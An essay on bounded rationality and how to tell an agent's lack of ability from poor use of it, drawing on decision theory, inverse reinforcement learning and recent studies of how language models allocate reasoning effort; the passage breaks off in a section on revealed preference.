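Defining the best action doesn't help an agent that can't find that action in time. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, distinguishes four standards of rationality that differ in how they treat the time needed for calculation.

A *perfectly rational* agent maximises its expected utility at every instant, given the information it has. Since calculation takes time, no real machine can do this except in trivial environments. A chess program could in principle search every line of play to the end, but its time would run out long before the search finished.

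Whether it is fair to hold real agents to such a standard depends partly on the principle that "ought implies can". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, some theorists dismiss the limits of real minds as irrelevant to how one ought to reason, while others try to accommodate them. Anyone who wants to separate rationality from capability has reason to accommodate them, because otherwise every shortage of computing power would count against an agent's rationality. Herbert Simon did so in the 1950s, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he introduced the term "bounded rationality" to argue against the perfectly rational agent of neoclassical economics. Simon's agents take the first option that is good enough. Russell and Subramanian think this describes many real agents well but gives no general account of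 how to design a good one.

A *calculatively rational* agent eventually arrives at the choice that would have been best when it started to think. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess program that picks the right move but may take 10^50 times too long.

An agent with *metalevel rationality* chooses its computations as well as its actions. For each decision, it does the calculation that gives the best result, taking into account the time spent. The British mathematician I. J. Good called this type II rationality. In a chess game with a time limit for each move, such an agent would examine exactly those positions that lead it to the best move in time. But working out which positions to examine is itself a calculation, often a harder one than choosing the move.

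*Bounded optimality* applies to the agent's whole program instead of its separate decisions. Russell and Subramanian define the bounded-optimal program as

the program l in L(M) that maximises V(l, M, E).

- M is the machine, which runs a program one step at a time.
- L(M) is the set of all programs that M can run.
- E is a set of environments, each with a probability.
- V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of what happens when M runs program l in those environments, including the effects of any delay.

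Some program always meets this standard. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold about 2^67,000,000 different programs, and at least one of them would score highest against a given group of chess opponents under tournament rules, even if nobody knows which.

The formula divides performance into two parts, as decision theory is supposed to. The value of the best program depends only on the machine and its environments, and the gap between that value and the actual program's value measures how well the program uses the machine. Unlike expected utility calculated from the agent's own beliefs and preferences, this measure does not separate bad beliefs from bad choices. The designer supplies the probabilities and utilities, so a false belief matters only if it makes the program do worse.

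Russell and Subramanian work this out for simple machines like the letter sorter. Suppose it has three rules for reading a postcode, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. With a fixed deadline of 6 seconds, the 0.5 rule is best because the 0.7 rule takes too long. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the value by 0.05, the 0.7 rule is best, with a net value of 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35. If the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the first 10 seconds, the 0.7 rule finishes in time 30% of the time and is worth 0.21, while the 0.5 rule finishes in time half the time and is worth 0.25. A sorter that used the 0.7 rule in this last case would fall 0.04 short of what its hardware allows, even though that rule is the most accurate.

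Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi say that bounded optimality is arguably the best framework for AI but is often difficult to attain. It is also hard to use as a test, because nobody can identify the best program for most real machines.

### Subtracting the cost of thinking

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, adapt bounded optimality to single decisions by people. They imagine all the methods that a person's brain could use to reach a decision. The resource-rational method is the one with the highest value of

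E[u(result)] − E[cost of thinking].

Lieder and Griffiths's formula for judging a method of thinking subtracts what the agent could have gained by using the same time and attention for something else. They give two versions, one that takes the expectation given the actual environment and one that takes it given the agent's information about the environment. The distinction between objective and subjective rationality therefore applies to methods of thinking too.

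This standard can show that an agent thinks too much as well as too little. Lieder and Griffiths review work on experiments in which people judge which way dots on a screen are moving and try to earn as many points per second as they can. That work found that people collect more evidence than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy requires. This contrasts with the common conclusion among researchers that people decide too quickly.

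Suppose two new agents, A and B, each have a question to answer. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and thinking further subtracts 0.10 from the score. Each agent has a 70% chance of being right if it answers now. Thinking further would raise that chance to 85% for A and 75% for B.

| | Value of answering now | Value of thinking first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.70 | 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75 | Think |
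| Agent B | 0.70 | 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65 | Answer now |

If both agents answer immediately, they get the same score, but only agent A has chosen irrationally, because it gave up 0.05 in expected value and B gave up nothing. A tester who compared each agent's accuracy with the best accuracy it could reach would also mark B down, because B could have been right 75% of the time.

The verdict on agent A depends on whether A knew how much thinking would help. If A had good reason to expect only 75%, answering at once was the best choice given its beliefs, and it lost 0.05 because it was misinformed about itself.

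In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article, the philosopher Matteo Colombo asked how close to the optimum an agent must come to count as rational. Reporting the loss itself avoids the need to choose a threshold. Agent A's loss is 0.05 out of a possible 0.75.

The example also suggests a way to test an agent without knowing exactly how good its thinking is. Thinking further is worthwhile when the gain in accuracy, multiplied by the value of a right answer, exceeds the cost. Agent B gains 5 percentage points, so it should think further only when a right answer is worth more than 2. If B thinks equally hard when a right answer is worth 1 and when it is worth 10, it is making a mistake in one of the two cases.

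### Calling any behaviour optimal

Agent A's choice is easy to defend if we can adjust the numbers. If thinking reduces the value of A's answer by 0.20 instead of 0.10, thinking first is worth only 0.65, and A was right to answer at once. Any reduction above 0.15 gives the same result. With enough freedom to choose an agent's limits, we can make any behaviour optimal under those limits.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus raised this objection in another of the commentaries. They argued that calling the brain optimal within its constraints is, in the limit, meaningless, because its architecture constrains everything it does. They also gave examples of mistakes that limited computing power does little to excuse, such as parachutists forgetting to pull their ripcords and people getting themselves killed while taking selfies.

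Dobromir Rahnev, a psychologist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, traced the problem to the method. When a model predicts badly, Lieder and Griffiths tell researchers to revise the limits they assumed and recalculate the optimum. Rahnev argued that for most laboratory tasks, researchers can easily find assumptions that make behaviour look nearly rational. For example, people who give too little weight to stated probabilities may be choosing optimally with a distorted sense of probability, or badly with a less distorted one. Rahnev argued that researchers can tell which only if they fix each person's limits before fitting the model.

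Lieder and Griffiths accept much of this. They recommend measuring limits independently, for instance with memory tests that motivate people to do their best. When researchers must assume a limit, they should check whether it also predicts behaviour that the model was not built to explain. Lieder and Griffiths also say that their method is a tool for discovering how the mind works and cannot prove that people are rational.

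In their reply, they observe that a poor result can come from a poor strategy, limited resources or both, and that assuming the strategy is optimal removes the ambiguity. This assumption is reasonable for someone trying to discover the agent's limits, but not for someone trying to measure its rationality, because it takes that rationality for granted.

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, grants that any strategy is optimal under some set of limits, but requires that the limits be material facts about the system. For a language model, these could include the number of layers in the network or the text it can currently take into account (its context window). An inability to avoid the error in question does not count as such a limit. Fleig-Goldstein proposes changing one of the limits to see whether the agent adapts. For example,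 a rule for choosing chess moves may suit a program that looks five moves ahead but not one that can look fifty ahead. If a programmer extends the search to fifty moves and the program keeps its old rule, it is no longer making the best use of its resources.

Even under this test, the program can be excused. Fleig-Goldstein counts its failure to change rules as a further limit, which makes the program optimal again. On this account, agents differ in the range of changes they can adapt to. A tester who wants a verdict on rationality has to list the limits beforehand and add none afterwards. This is easier with AI agents than with people, because the tester can count the computation an agent uses and set a penalty for it as part of the task. If the instructions state that the penalty for extra thinking is 0.10, nobody can later excuse agent A by supposing that it was 0.20.

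### Deciding how long to think

Agent A had to work out whether thinking was worthwhile, which also takes thinking. If it first had to decide whether that calculation was worthwhile, it would need another, and so on. Full metalevel rationality runs into this regress because it demands the best possible deliberation for every decision.

Russell and Subramanian's solution is to look for the program that does best overall. Suppose half of an agent's questions gain as much from thinking as agent A's question did, and the other half gain as little as agent B's. The agent earns 0.70 on average if it always answers at once, and the same if it always thinks first, because thinking earns 0.75 on the first kind and 0.65 on the second. Thinking only when that earns more would bring the average to 0.725, minus whatever the agent loses by telling the two kinds apart. If that loss is more than 0.025 per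 question, the best program doesn't try to tell them apart. It might answer every question at once, and so make the wrong decision about thinking half of the time.

A single bad decision is weak evidence of irrationality because, as Lieder and Griffiths argue against Davis and Marcus, even a resource-rational person will sometimes be too impulsive and sometimes overthink. Their reply is fair, but it makes the standard harder to test, because a researcher has to know the whole range of situations in which the agent's habits are supposed to work well. For people, as Rahnev pointed out, that range includes their ancestors' environments.

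According to Lieder and Griffiths, evolution, childhood development and learning find the good program, so a person only has to follow a simple rule. Training can do something similar for a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a small model to begin each response by choosing among three modes: answering as quickly as possible, reasoning briefly and reasoning at length. The reward favoured each mode at a different response length. After training on maths problems, the model used all three modes and was more accurate in the two shorter ones, which suggests that it used them for easier problems. Its overall accuracy stayed close to that of the original model.

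The model makes this choice with a single token, a piece of text no longer than a word, so deciding how long to think takes almost no computation. But agents A and B would need to do more than sort problems by difficulty, because long reasoning doesn't help with a problem that is too hard for the model. Such a problem should get as little of it as an easy one.

### Hardware, weights or a single run

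Bounded optimality requires separating the machine, which sets the limits, from the program, which the tester judges. It is not obvious which parts of a language model count as the machine and which as the program.

If the machine is the computer hardware, the alternatives to a given model include every other network that could run on the same chips, and some of these are probably far better than any existing model. A model that can't multiply would count as irrational, because a network with different weights could multiply on the same chips. Nearly every difference in capability would then count as a difference in rationality.

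If the trained weights also count as part of the machine, however, the model has no other program to run and therefore can't fall short of the best one. The weights determine how likely each response to a prompt is, so only the prompt and the random choice of each token can still change the output. If we also treat the prompt and the random choices in a single run as fixed, no other answer was possible.

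A useful standard has to lie somewhere between the hardware and the weights. Lieder and Griffiths's account of human thinking suggests how to construct one. They start with a set of elementary operations the mind can perform, such as counting and recalling, and look for the best way to use them. For a language model, the set could contain whatever the model does reliably on request, such as checking a sum or ranking ten items by value.

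The verdict depends on which operations we assume the agent has. Lieder and Griffiths give Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, as an example of an operation people may lack. If they do lack it, a person who answers 95% in the virus problem may be making the best of a limited mind, although Stanovich and West count this answer as irrational.

Practice can also remove a limit. Davis and Marcus mention the method of loci, in which people memorise items by imagining them along a familiar route. People with ordinary brains can learn to remember far more this way, so a poor memory for long numbers is not a fixed limit of the hardware. Whether it counts as one of a person's limits depends on how much time the tester allows for learning.

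*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) describes an experiment on whether training fixes how a model divides its effort, or whether the model can change this from one run to the next. The experiment used two open models from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, whose users can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. On six reasoning tasks, the setting did not change how closely the models' effort matched how difficult people find the problems. This would be expected if training had fixed the division of effort and the setting only limited the total. In that case, poor allocation would be a lasting property of the model, and a tester could measure it over many runs. The result doesn't show whether the allocation is good, because more thinking does not always help a model with problems that people find difficult.

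### How language models spend their reasoning

A more direct test of rational effort is to vary what a right answer is worth. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 maths questions, with a single token budget for each exam. The models could see all the questions and their point values from the start, and could answer in any order, skip questions or return to them later. In one version, each question was worth a random number of points from 1 to 15, regardless of its difficulty or position.

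A question's point value had almost no effect on how many tokens the models spent on it. The correlation between the two averaged 0.00 in exams of 5 questions, 0.04 in exams of 10 and 0.11 in exams of 20. Position mattered much more. When all questions had the same value, the models mostly followed the order on the page and spent less on later questions, with a correlation between position and effort of −0.17 in the shortest exams and −0.48 in the longest. In exams of 20, the five locally run models did no reasoning on about half of the questions.

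A good allocator would skip a 15-point question that it couldn't solve and spend few tokens on an easy one, so its spending would not be strictly proportional to points. But because the points were assigned at random, valuable questions were as hard as the rest on average, and a model that had to leave out half the questions should have favoured the valuable ones. The result for exams of 5 counts less against the models, since they could work on most of the questions. None of the seven models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the strongest current models may do better.

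Fan and colleagues call the allocation of a shared budget a distinct capability, which would make this a failure of ability. Some of their evidence supports that view. Models told to plan their use of the budget spread their effort over more questions but still did not favour the valuable ones. But a model that can solve these problems can surely compare 15 with 1, and that is the only other skill it needs to start with the questions worth most. Estimating how many tokens each question will take is harder. A tester could separate these explanations by asking the models to work in order of value. If they did so and scored higher, that would show they already had at least part of the ability but had not used it.

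In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about four models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each problem listed several variables and a set of trials, and the model had to find the two variables that determined the outcome. It could test one pair at a time, or go through the trials and eliminate the pairs each one ruled out. With few variables, the models mostly tested pairs. As the number of variables grew, they turned more often to elimination, which can rule out many pairs at once. When the outcome depended on whether the two variables matched or differed, each trial eliminated fewer pairs. The models turned to elimination less on these problems, and the Qwen models hardly used it at all.

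Hu and colleagues infer that models can become resource-rational without any explicit reward for saving computation. Their results show that the models adapt their method to the problem, but are weaker evidence that the adaptation is optimal, because Hu and colleagues did not independently measure the resources each method used. To explain the exception, they suggest that keeping track of many pairs may use more resources than it saves when elimination is slow. This is plausible, but one can assume a limit of this kind after seeing the behaviour. The number of variables and trials together explained only a modest part of the variation in which method the models used.

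The two sets of results are compatible. Fan and colleagues also found that harder questions received more tokens, with a correlation of 0.33 in the shortest exams and 0.11 in the longest. They interpret this as a model reacting to difficulty once it is already working on a question, and continuing while the budget lasts. Reacting to difficulty is often sensible, but it would not have been enough for agents A and B, because both had a 70% chance of being right at first and only A stood to gain enough from thinking to make it worthwhile. Hu and colleagues did not vary the value of a right answer, and when Fan and colleagues did, the models barely responded.

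## Why behaviour alone does not settle the division

Fan and colleagues could judge how their models used a token budget because each exam stated what every question was worth. An observer who doesn't know what an agent wants has a harder task, because a bad choice for one goal may be a good choice for another. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that an observer can't separate an agent's goal from its rationality by behaviour alone, even when the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

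In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers from a person's actions which rewards would explain them. Most methods assume that the person chooses the best action, apart from some random noise. But people also make systematic mistakes, and a program that doesn't account for these will treat them as preferences. For instance, it might infer that someone who loses every game of chess in the same way is trying to lose. To avoid this, the program has to infer the person's goal and irrationality together.

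### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The planner, p, maps reward functions to policies and contains all of the agent's rationality and irrationality, including its biases. Together they explain a policy π if p(R) = π.

For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. One such planner returns the policy whatever reward function it receives. Knowing an agent's whole policy therefore rules out no reward functions, only planners that could never produce the policy under any reward function.

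Agent B from the invoice example has just finished its first pass and is in one of two states. In the "unasked" state nobody has requested a second pass, and in the "asked" state somebody has. It can either submit its results or check them again, and its policy is to submit when unasked and check when asked. The natural explanation is that agent B wants to find errors, so checking has the higher reward in both states, but its planner fails to select checking without a request. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other explanations that fit any policy equally well. They call these explanations degenerate because each copies the policy into the planner or the reward function.

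One way to divide agent B's behaviour into a reward and a planner is to give every action a reward of 0 and use a planner that returns agent B's policy whatever the reward.

Another gives agent B a reward of 1 for each action it takes and 0 for the alternative. A greedy planner, which always picks the action with the highest immediate reward, will then check when asked and submit otherwise.

The last explanation reverses the sign of the rewards in the greedy one and has the planner pick the action with the lowest immediate reward. Since −1 is less than 0, the planner makes the same choices.

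| State | Action | Does agent B take it? | Reward with the greedy planner | Reward with the reversed planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unasked | Submit | Yes | 1 | −1 |
| Unasked | Check | No | 0 | 0 |
| Asked | Submit | No | 0 | 0 |
| Asked | Check | Yes | 1 | −1 |

The three explanations imply very different levels of rationality for agent B. If every reward is 0, the agent can't make a mistake, because every action earns the same reward. With the greedy planner, it is perfectly rational and collects the highest possible reward in each state. With the reversed planner, it is as irrational as an agent can be, because it always takes the worst available action.

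Further observation would not help, because the policy already covers everything agent B would do. Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. For example, doubling all the rewards is harmless because it does not change which actions are best. If the observer knows that the agent always acts optimally, watching it in enough different environments can remove much of the remaining doubt about its reward function. When the agent's rationality is unknown, the ambiguity is not harmless, and watching the agent in more environments does not remove it.

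### Why simplicity does not pick out the sensible explanation

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler explanations doesn't help rule out the degenerate ones, even though these look contrived and scientists usually deal with contrived hypotheses this way. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by K, the length of its shortest program, as Legg and Hutter do for environments.

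An explanation of a policy consists of a planner and a reward function. Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so describing the policy takes at most a few more bits than describing its simplest explanation. A few more lines of code turn the policy into a degenerate explanation, such as "return this policy whatever the reward". Suppose the simplest explanation takes 1,000 bits, applying the planner takes 10 and the extra lines take 20. The degenerate explanation then takes at most 1,030 bits. The sensible explanation takes at least 1,000, so it can be at most 30 bits shorter than the degenerate one, and it may be far longer.

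Reversing the signs also takes only a few bits, and it can be applied to the sensible explanation too. An agent that wants to find errors and is fairly good at it becomes one that wants to miss errors and is bad at missing them, so a preference for simplicity hardly distinguishes the two explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. For anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, it would have to include why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and nobody has found a simple procedure for deriving the sensible explanation from behaviour.

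These considerations show that the sensible explanation is complex, but human behaviour is complex too. If people have goals and pursue them imperfectly, the shortest program for their behaviour may describe those goals and the imperfect way people pursue them. The degenerate explanations, which need a copy of the policy, would then be slightly longer than the sensible one. So the conjecture remains open, though the point about reversed signs doesn't depend on it.

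Under a rule that halves an explanation's probability with each extra bit, a 10-bit difference favours the shorter explanation by about 1,000 to 1. The choice of programming language therefore matters a great deal, because it affects how long each explanation is. Translating programs from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages. We could even invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the single symbol 0 and every other explanation is enormously long.

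Armstrong and Mindermann limit their result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. They say that what makes a language reasonable is an open problem. This is a gap in the result, but it gives little support to the hope that simplicity will identify an agent's goal. A language that reliably made the sensible explanations shortest would need a built-in view of what is sensible, and that view, rather than simplicity, would identify the goal.

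Penalising explanations that are slow to compute doesn't help much either. The indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy itself. The greedy planner is slower because it calls the policy once for every possible action, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that it can avoid these repeated calls if it can read the reward function's code.

### Unused ability or missing ability

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem separates goals from planners, and their planner combines what an agent is able to do with how well it uses that ability. The theorem therefore does not directly address the division between capability and its use, but we can infer that a similar argument applies. Suppose we know that an agent wants to judge as many invoices correctly as possible, and it scores 70. It may have unused ability, like agent B, or it may be doing the best it can, like agent A. An agent with any capability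 of 70 or more could use it in a way that scores exactly 70.

The parallel between goals and capability is imperfect, because behaviour is compatible with any goal but does set a lower limit on capability. An agent that reliably scores 70 must be able to score 70. Behaviour sets no upper limit, since an agent may always have abilities that it never shows.

Agent B's full policy also includes the 90 it reaches when asked to check again. But the observer still has to decide whether the request revealed an ability agent B already had or supplied the skill of knowing when to check. If the request supplied that skill, agent B had a capability of 70 before the request and used all of it. Observers who disagree about this agree on everything agent B does, so no further behaviour could settle the question.

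### Adding assumptions about what is reasonable

People judge each other's goals and mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions not drawn from observation about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. One such assumption is that people are at least weakly rational. With a few of these assumptions, an observer can reject the degenerate explanations.

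It is uncertain how many labelled examples a program needs to tell preferences from biases. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic case in which programmers label a few examples of each and the program generalises from them. Once it roughly understands what a preference is, it can learn more from psychology papers and novels. Without the labelled examples, these texts are of little use, because the program can treat every sentence as one more action to predict, much as we decline to take a dishonest politician's speech literally. The same problem arises when an AI agent reports its own goal, since the report is also part of its behaviour.

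In Armstrong's pessimistic case, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few examples to separate. He argues that anchoring is formally very close to a preference. Someone who offers more for a bottle of wine after seeing a high number behaves much like someone who offers more because the label is attractive, but most people would call only the first behaviour a mistake.

Testers of AI agents often know what the agent's training rewarded, which gives them an advantage over observers of people. They can reasonably start by assuming that the agent pursues something similar. But training can also produce an agent that pursues something else that usually occurred alongside the reward, so the assumption may fail in new situations.

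### Stating the goal in the prompt

A tester can also tell the agent what to aim for. If the agent adopts the stated goal, the tester knows the reward function and only has to work out the planner. The tester can then give the agent many goals and see how its behaviour changes, which reveals much more about the planner than watching it pursue a single goal.

Varying the prompt does not formally avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. An agent observes its prompt, so we can treat each prompt as a different state and construct the degenerate explanations again. But rejecting them now requires only a mild assumption. If an agent does roughly what a wide range of prompts ask, it is reasonable to believe that it is pursuing the goals they state.

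However, stating the goal does not distinguish an agent that lacks an ability from one that has it but does not use it. An agent that has exactly the same goal as the tester can still fall short for either reason.

### Changing the environment and watching

An agent's behaviour in one environment may be a poor guide to what it would do in another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much an observer can predict, under assumptions that favour the observer. In their main results, the agent always takes the action that is best according to its own model of the world, and its predictions about the original environment are correct. The observer knows the utility the agent is trying to maximise, but not what the agent believes about the causes of the events it has seen.

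One of their examples is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. In its records, 40% of patients have a certain level of blood pressure. Among these patients, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. A hospital wants to use the AI for patients whose blood pressure is at that level only because of another drug. These patients may differ in other ways from people who naturally have this blood pressure, so the AI might not choose treatment 1, even though it seems obvious that it would.

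Bellot and colleagues give two models of the world that fit the records exactly. In one, treatment 1 would work for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 would work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. The AI might hold either model, so the observer can't predict its choice. Across all the models that fit, the advantage the AI might see in treatment 1 ranges from −0.4 to 0.8. If it chose treatment 0 and patients did badly, the records would not show whether it had reasoned well from a false model or badly from a true one.

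Records from several environments narrow this range. If the AI knows only that something about the environment has changed, its past behaviour rules out no choice. Most of these limits concern beliefs, but Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that pursues its own substitute for the intended goal. If the observer knows nothing about how the substitute relates to the goal, past behaviour again rules out nothing. If the substitute indicates success in at least 90% of the cases where the real measure does, the possible advantage of treatment 1 in the example ranges from −0.64 to 0.82, which is only slightly wider than before.

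Since these predictions are so uncertain, a tester has to observe the agent in new environments. Arghal and colleagues did this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. The model could see the whole grid and chose one move at a time. On average, 97% of its moves were optimal on 7×7 grids and 79% on 15×15 grids. It also did worse when there were more walls.

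They then changed 300 grids in four ways that kept the difficulty the same: reflecting the grid, rotating it by 90 degrees, exchanging its rows and columns, and swapping the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance, so its errors don't seem to come from a quirk such as being better at moving left than up. But an agent could pass this test whether it was unable to find its way past many walls or was able to but didn't take enough care.

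A more revealing test used grids in which a locked door blocked the way and the model had to collect a key first. It reached the goal in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. The researchers then removed the door, which made the task easier and the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of the moves that took it off a shortest route went towards the key. When a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model picked it up in 67% of runs.

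A model that can fetch a key, open a door and reach the goal can surely reach it when there is no door, so the detours don't look like a lack of ability, but they could have several other causes. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress, as in many games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. If so, the model was partly pursuing another goal. It may also have believed that it needed the key, since the prompt explained how keys work and stressed that the agent must have one to open a door. Or it may have had the right goal and belief but planned carelessly.

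Some changes to the environment make the two kinds of failure even harder to separate. When the researchers hid parts of the grid until the agent came near them, GPT-OSS-20B kept returning to areas it had explored and walked towards dead ends it had already seen. More reasoning effort didn't help, and the stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking made similar mistakes. The researchers left this version out of the main study, partly because they could not tell whether the models were unable to do better or were not pursuing the goal.

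### Looking inside the model

Two agents that behave identically may work differently inside. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who has to call or fold. Her cards are very strong, but Bob has been playing as if he holds the one hand that beats them. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants to win money and trusts her cards, or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and believes from his play that he has the better hand.

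If Alice were a program, her code might settle the matter. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below 50%. But this works only if the variable named "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. The variables in a neural network have no names, and researchers have to work out what they represent.

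Arghal and colleagues tried to do this with probes. A network's activations are the numbers its units produce as it processes an input, and a probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from them. One probe predicted what was in each square of the grid from activations just before the model began to reason, and was right about 70% of the time. It placed the agent and the goal within two steps of their true positions on average, even in the largest grids, but was worse at locating walls. A simpler linear probe, which only adds up weighted activations, was 39% accurate on 11×11 grids, compared with 76% for the more complex probe.

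Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves. Before the model reasoned, the probe got the next move right 42% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and all of the next five moves right 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1%. After the model reasoned, the probe got the next move right 66% of the time. The activations therefore contain some information about a plan as well as a rough map.

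The decoded map lets us ask whether a bad move was a sensible response to a false belief. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 58% were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid, not from a failure to pursue the goal. This is plausible, but the decoded map is an imperfect guide to what the model believed. About 87% of all moves were optimal on the real grid and only 82.5% on the decoded map. If the map showed the model's beliefs exactly, we would expect the opposite. A map with random errors would also make some wrong moves look optimal, so the 58% is hard to interpret without knowing the equivalent figure for such a map.

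Even knowing the model's beliefs perfectly would not settle the division between ability and use. Its beliefs about a grid may be imprecise because the network can't represent a large grid precisely, or because it didn't read the grid carefully enough. The researchers ran the model at low reasoning effort because at higher settings it didn't finish reasoning about the hardest grids within 10,000 tokens. Anyone who uses their results to judge the model's rationality has to decide whether to count low effort as one of its limits.

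A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. To test this, the researchers recorded activations on one grid and copied them into a run on another, where the agent or the goal was in a different place. If the model relies on the copied activations, its move should change. Copying activations in one layer at a time changed the move in none of 456 runs. Copying them in all layers at once changed it when done at some positions in the text. But replacing all the activations at the positions that describe the grid is close to showing the model a different grid, so the result gives little evidence about where the model keeps its map. Arghal and colleagues say that the causal link between these representations and the model's behaviour has not yet been established.

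A failed probe is also hard to interpret. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained another classifier to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned, but it did no better than chance. They argue that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. But a network's weights determine everything it does, and running each network on examples of both tasks would probably reveal which one it had learned, so the information was most likely in the weights in a form the classifier could not detect.

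### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude more broadly that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any score describes how well a chosen model fits the agent. A mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese may want this piece, any cheese or any food, and all three goals would lead it along the same route. If the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a searching mouse looks no different from a wandering one. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, which soon becomes impractical to calculate. They also argue that a goal may lie partly outside the agent. A mouse that only looks for something yellow may still be searching for cheese if the yellow things around it are cheese.

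These examples show that behaviour often fits several goals, but there may still be a fact about which goal an agent has. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves note that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent. They are also open to measures of goal-directedness as practical tools, if researchers state the assumptions behind them and apply them in suitable settings.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) extends the argument from goals to agency itself. Before deciding whether something is an agent, an observer must choose where it ends and its surroundings begin, which variables count as causes of its actions, what counts as pursuing a goal, and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that agency would then depend on the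 observer's perspective and not be an objective feature of a system. They agree that behaviour is not enough, since the best poker player can lose through bad luck, and propose looking at how a system processes information. On their account, a system can be an agent only if its own activity changes how it transforms its inputs. This condition might help identify agents, but it would not show how well an agent uses its abilities.

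Their objection goes too far, at least for the division between capability and rationality. Speed also depends on a frame of reference. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and both are objective once we have said which frame we mean. Similarly, once a tester has fixed the agent's boundary, its goal and a list of its abilities, it is a matter of fact how close the agent comes to the best those abilities allow. Two testers with different lists may reach different verdicts on agent B, and both may be right.

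Some tests need fewer of these choices than others. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's component skills separately and calculate the best result those skills allow, so they need to specify a goal and a list of skills. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this method could, in theory, separate being directed towards a goal from being able to reach it. Tests of choice consistency don't require the tester to know the agent's goal, because they check only whether its choices could all come from one stable preference ordering.

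## Testing whether an agent's choices are consistent

A consistency test compares a person's choices with each other instead of marking each one right or wrong. Someone can prefer either tea or coffee and still pass. They fail only if they favour tea in one choice and coffee in another when nothing relevant has changed.

A weak agent can stick to one ranking of its options as well as a strong one can, so consistency seems to measure rationality independently of capability. Whether it is really independent depends on how much calculation the choices require.

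### Transitivity and revealed preference

The simplest requirement is *transitivity*. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. If it prefers C to A instead, its preferences form a cycle, and no ranking of the three options fits them.

Shoppers choose among all the combinations of goods they can afford, so economists apply the same idea to budgets. An agent that buys bundle x when it could have afforded bundle y reveals that it likes x at least as much as y. If y would have cost less, the agent reveals that it strictly prefers x, since otherwise it could have bought y and a little extra. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, extends transitivity to these purchases. If an agent has revealed, directly or through a chain of purchases, that it likes x at least as much as y, then

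cost of x at the prices at which the agent bought y ≥ what the agent paid for y.

In other words, the agent must not buy y when x would have been cheaper.

A shop sells two goods, and (2, 4) means two units of the first and four of the second. An agent with 10 to spend goes there twice.

| | Prices | Agent buys | Cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trip | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 2 + 8 = 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
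| Second trip | (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 8 + 2 = 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

On the first trip, the agent could have bought (4, 2) and had 2 left over, so choosing (2, 4) instead revealed a strict preference for it. On the second trip, the agent revealed the opposite preference. Both times, it bought more of the more expensive good.

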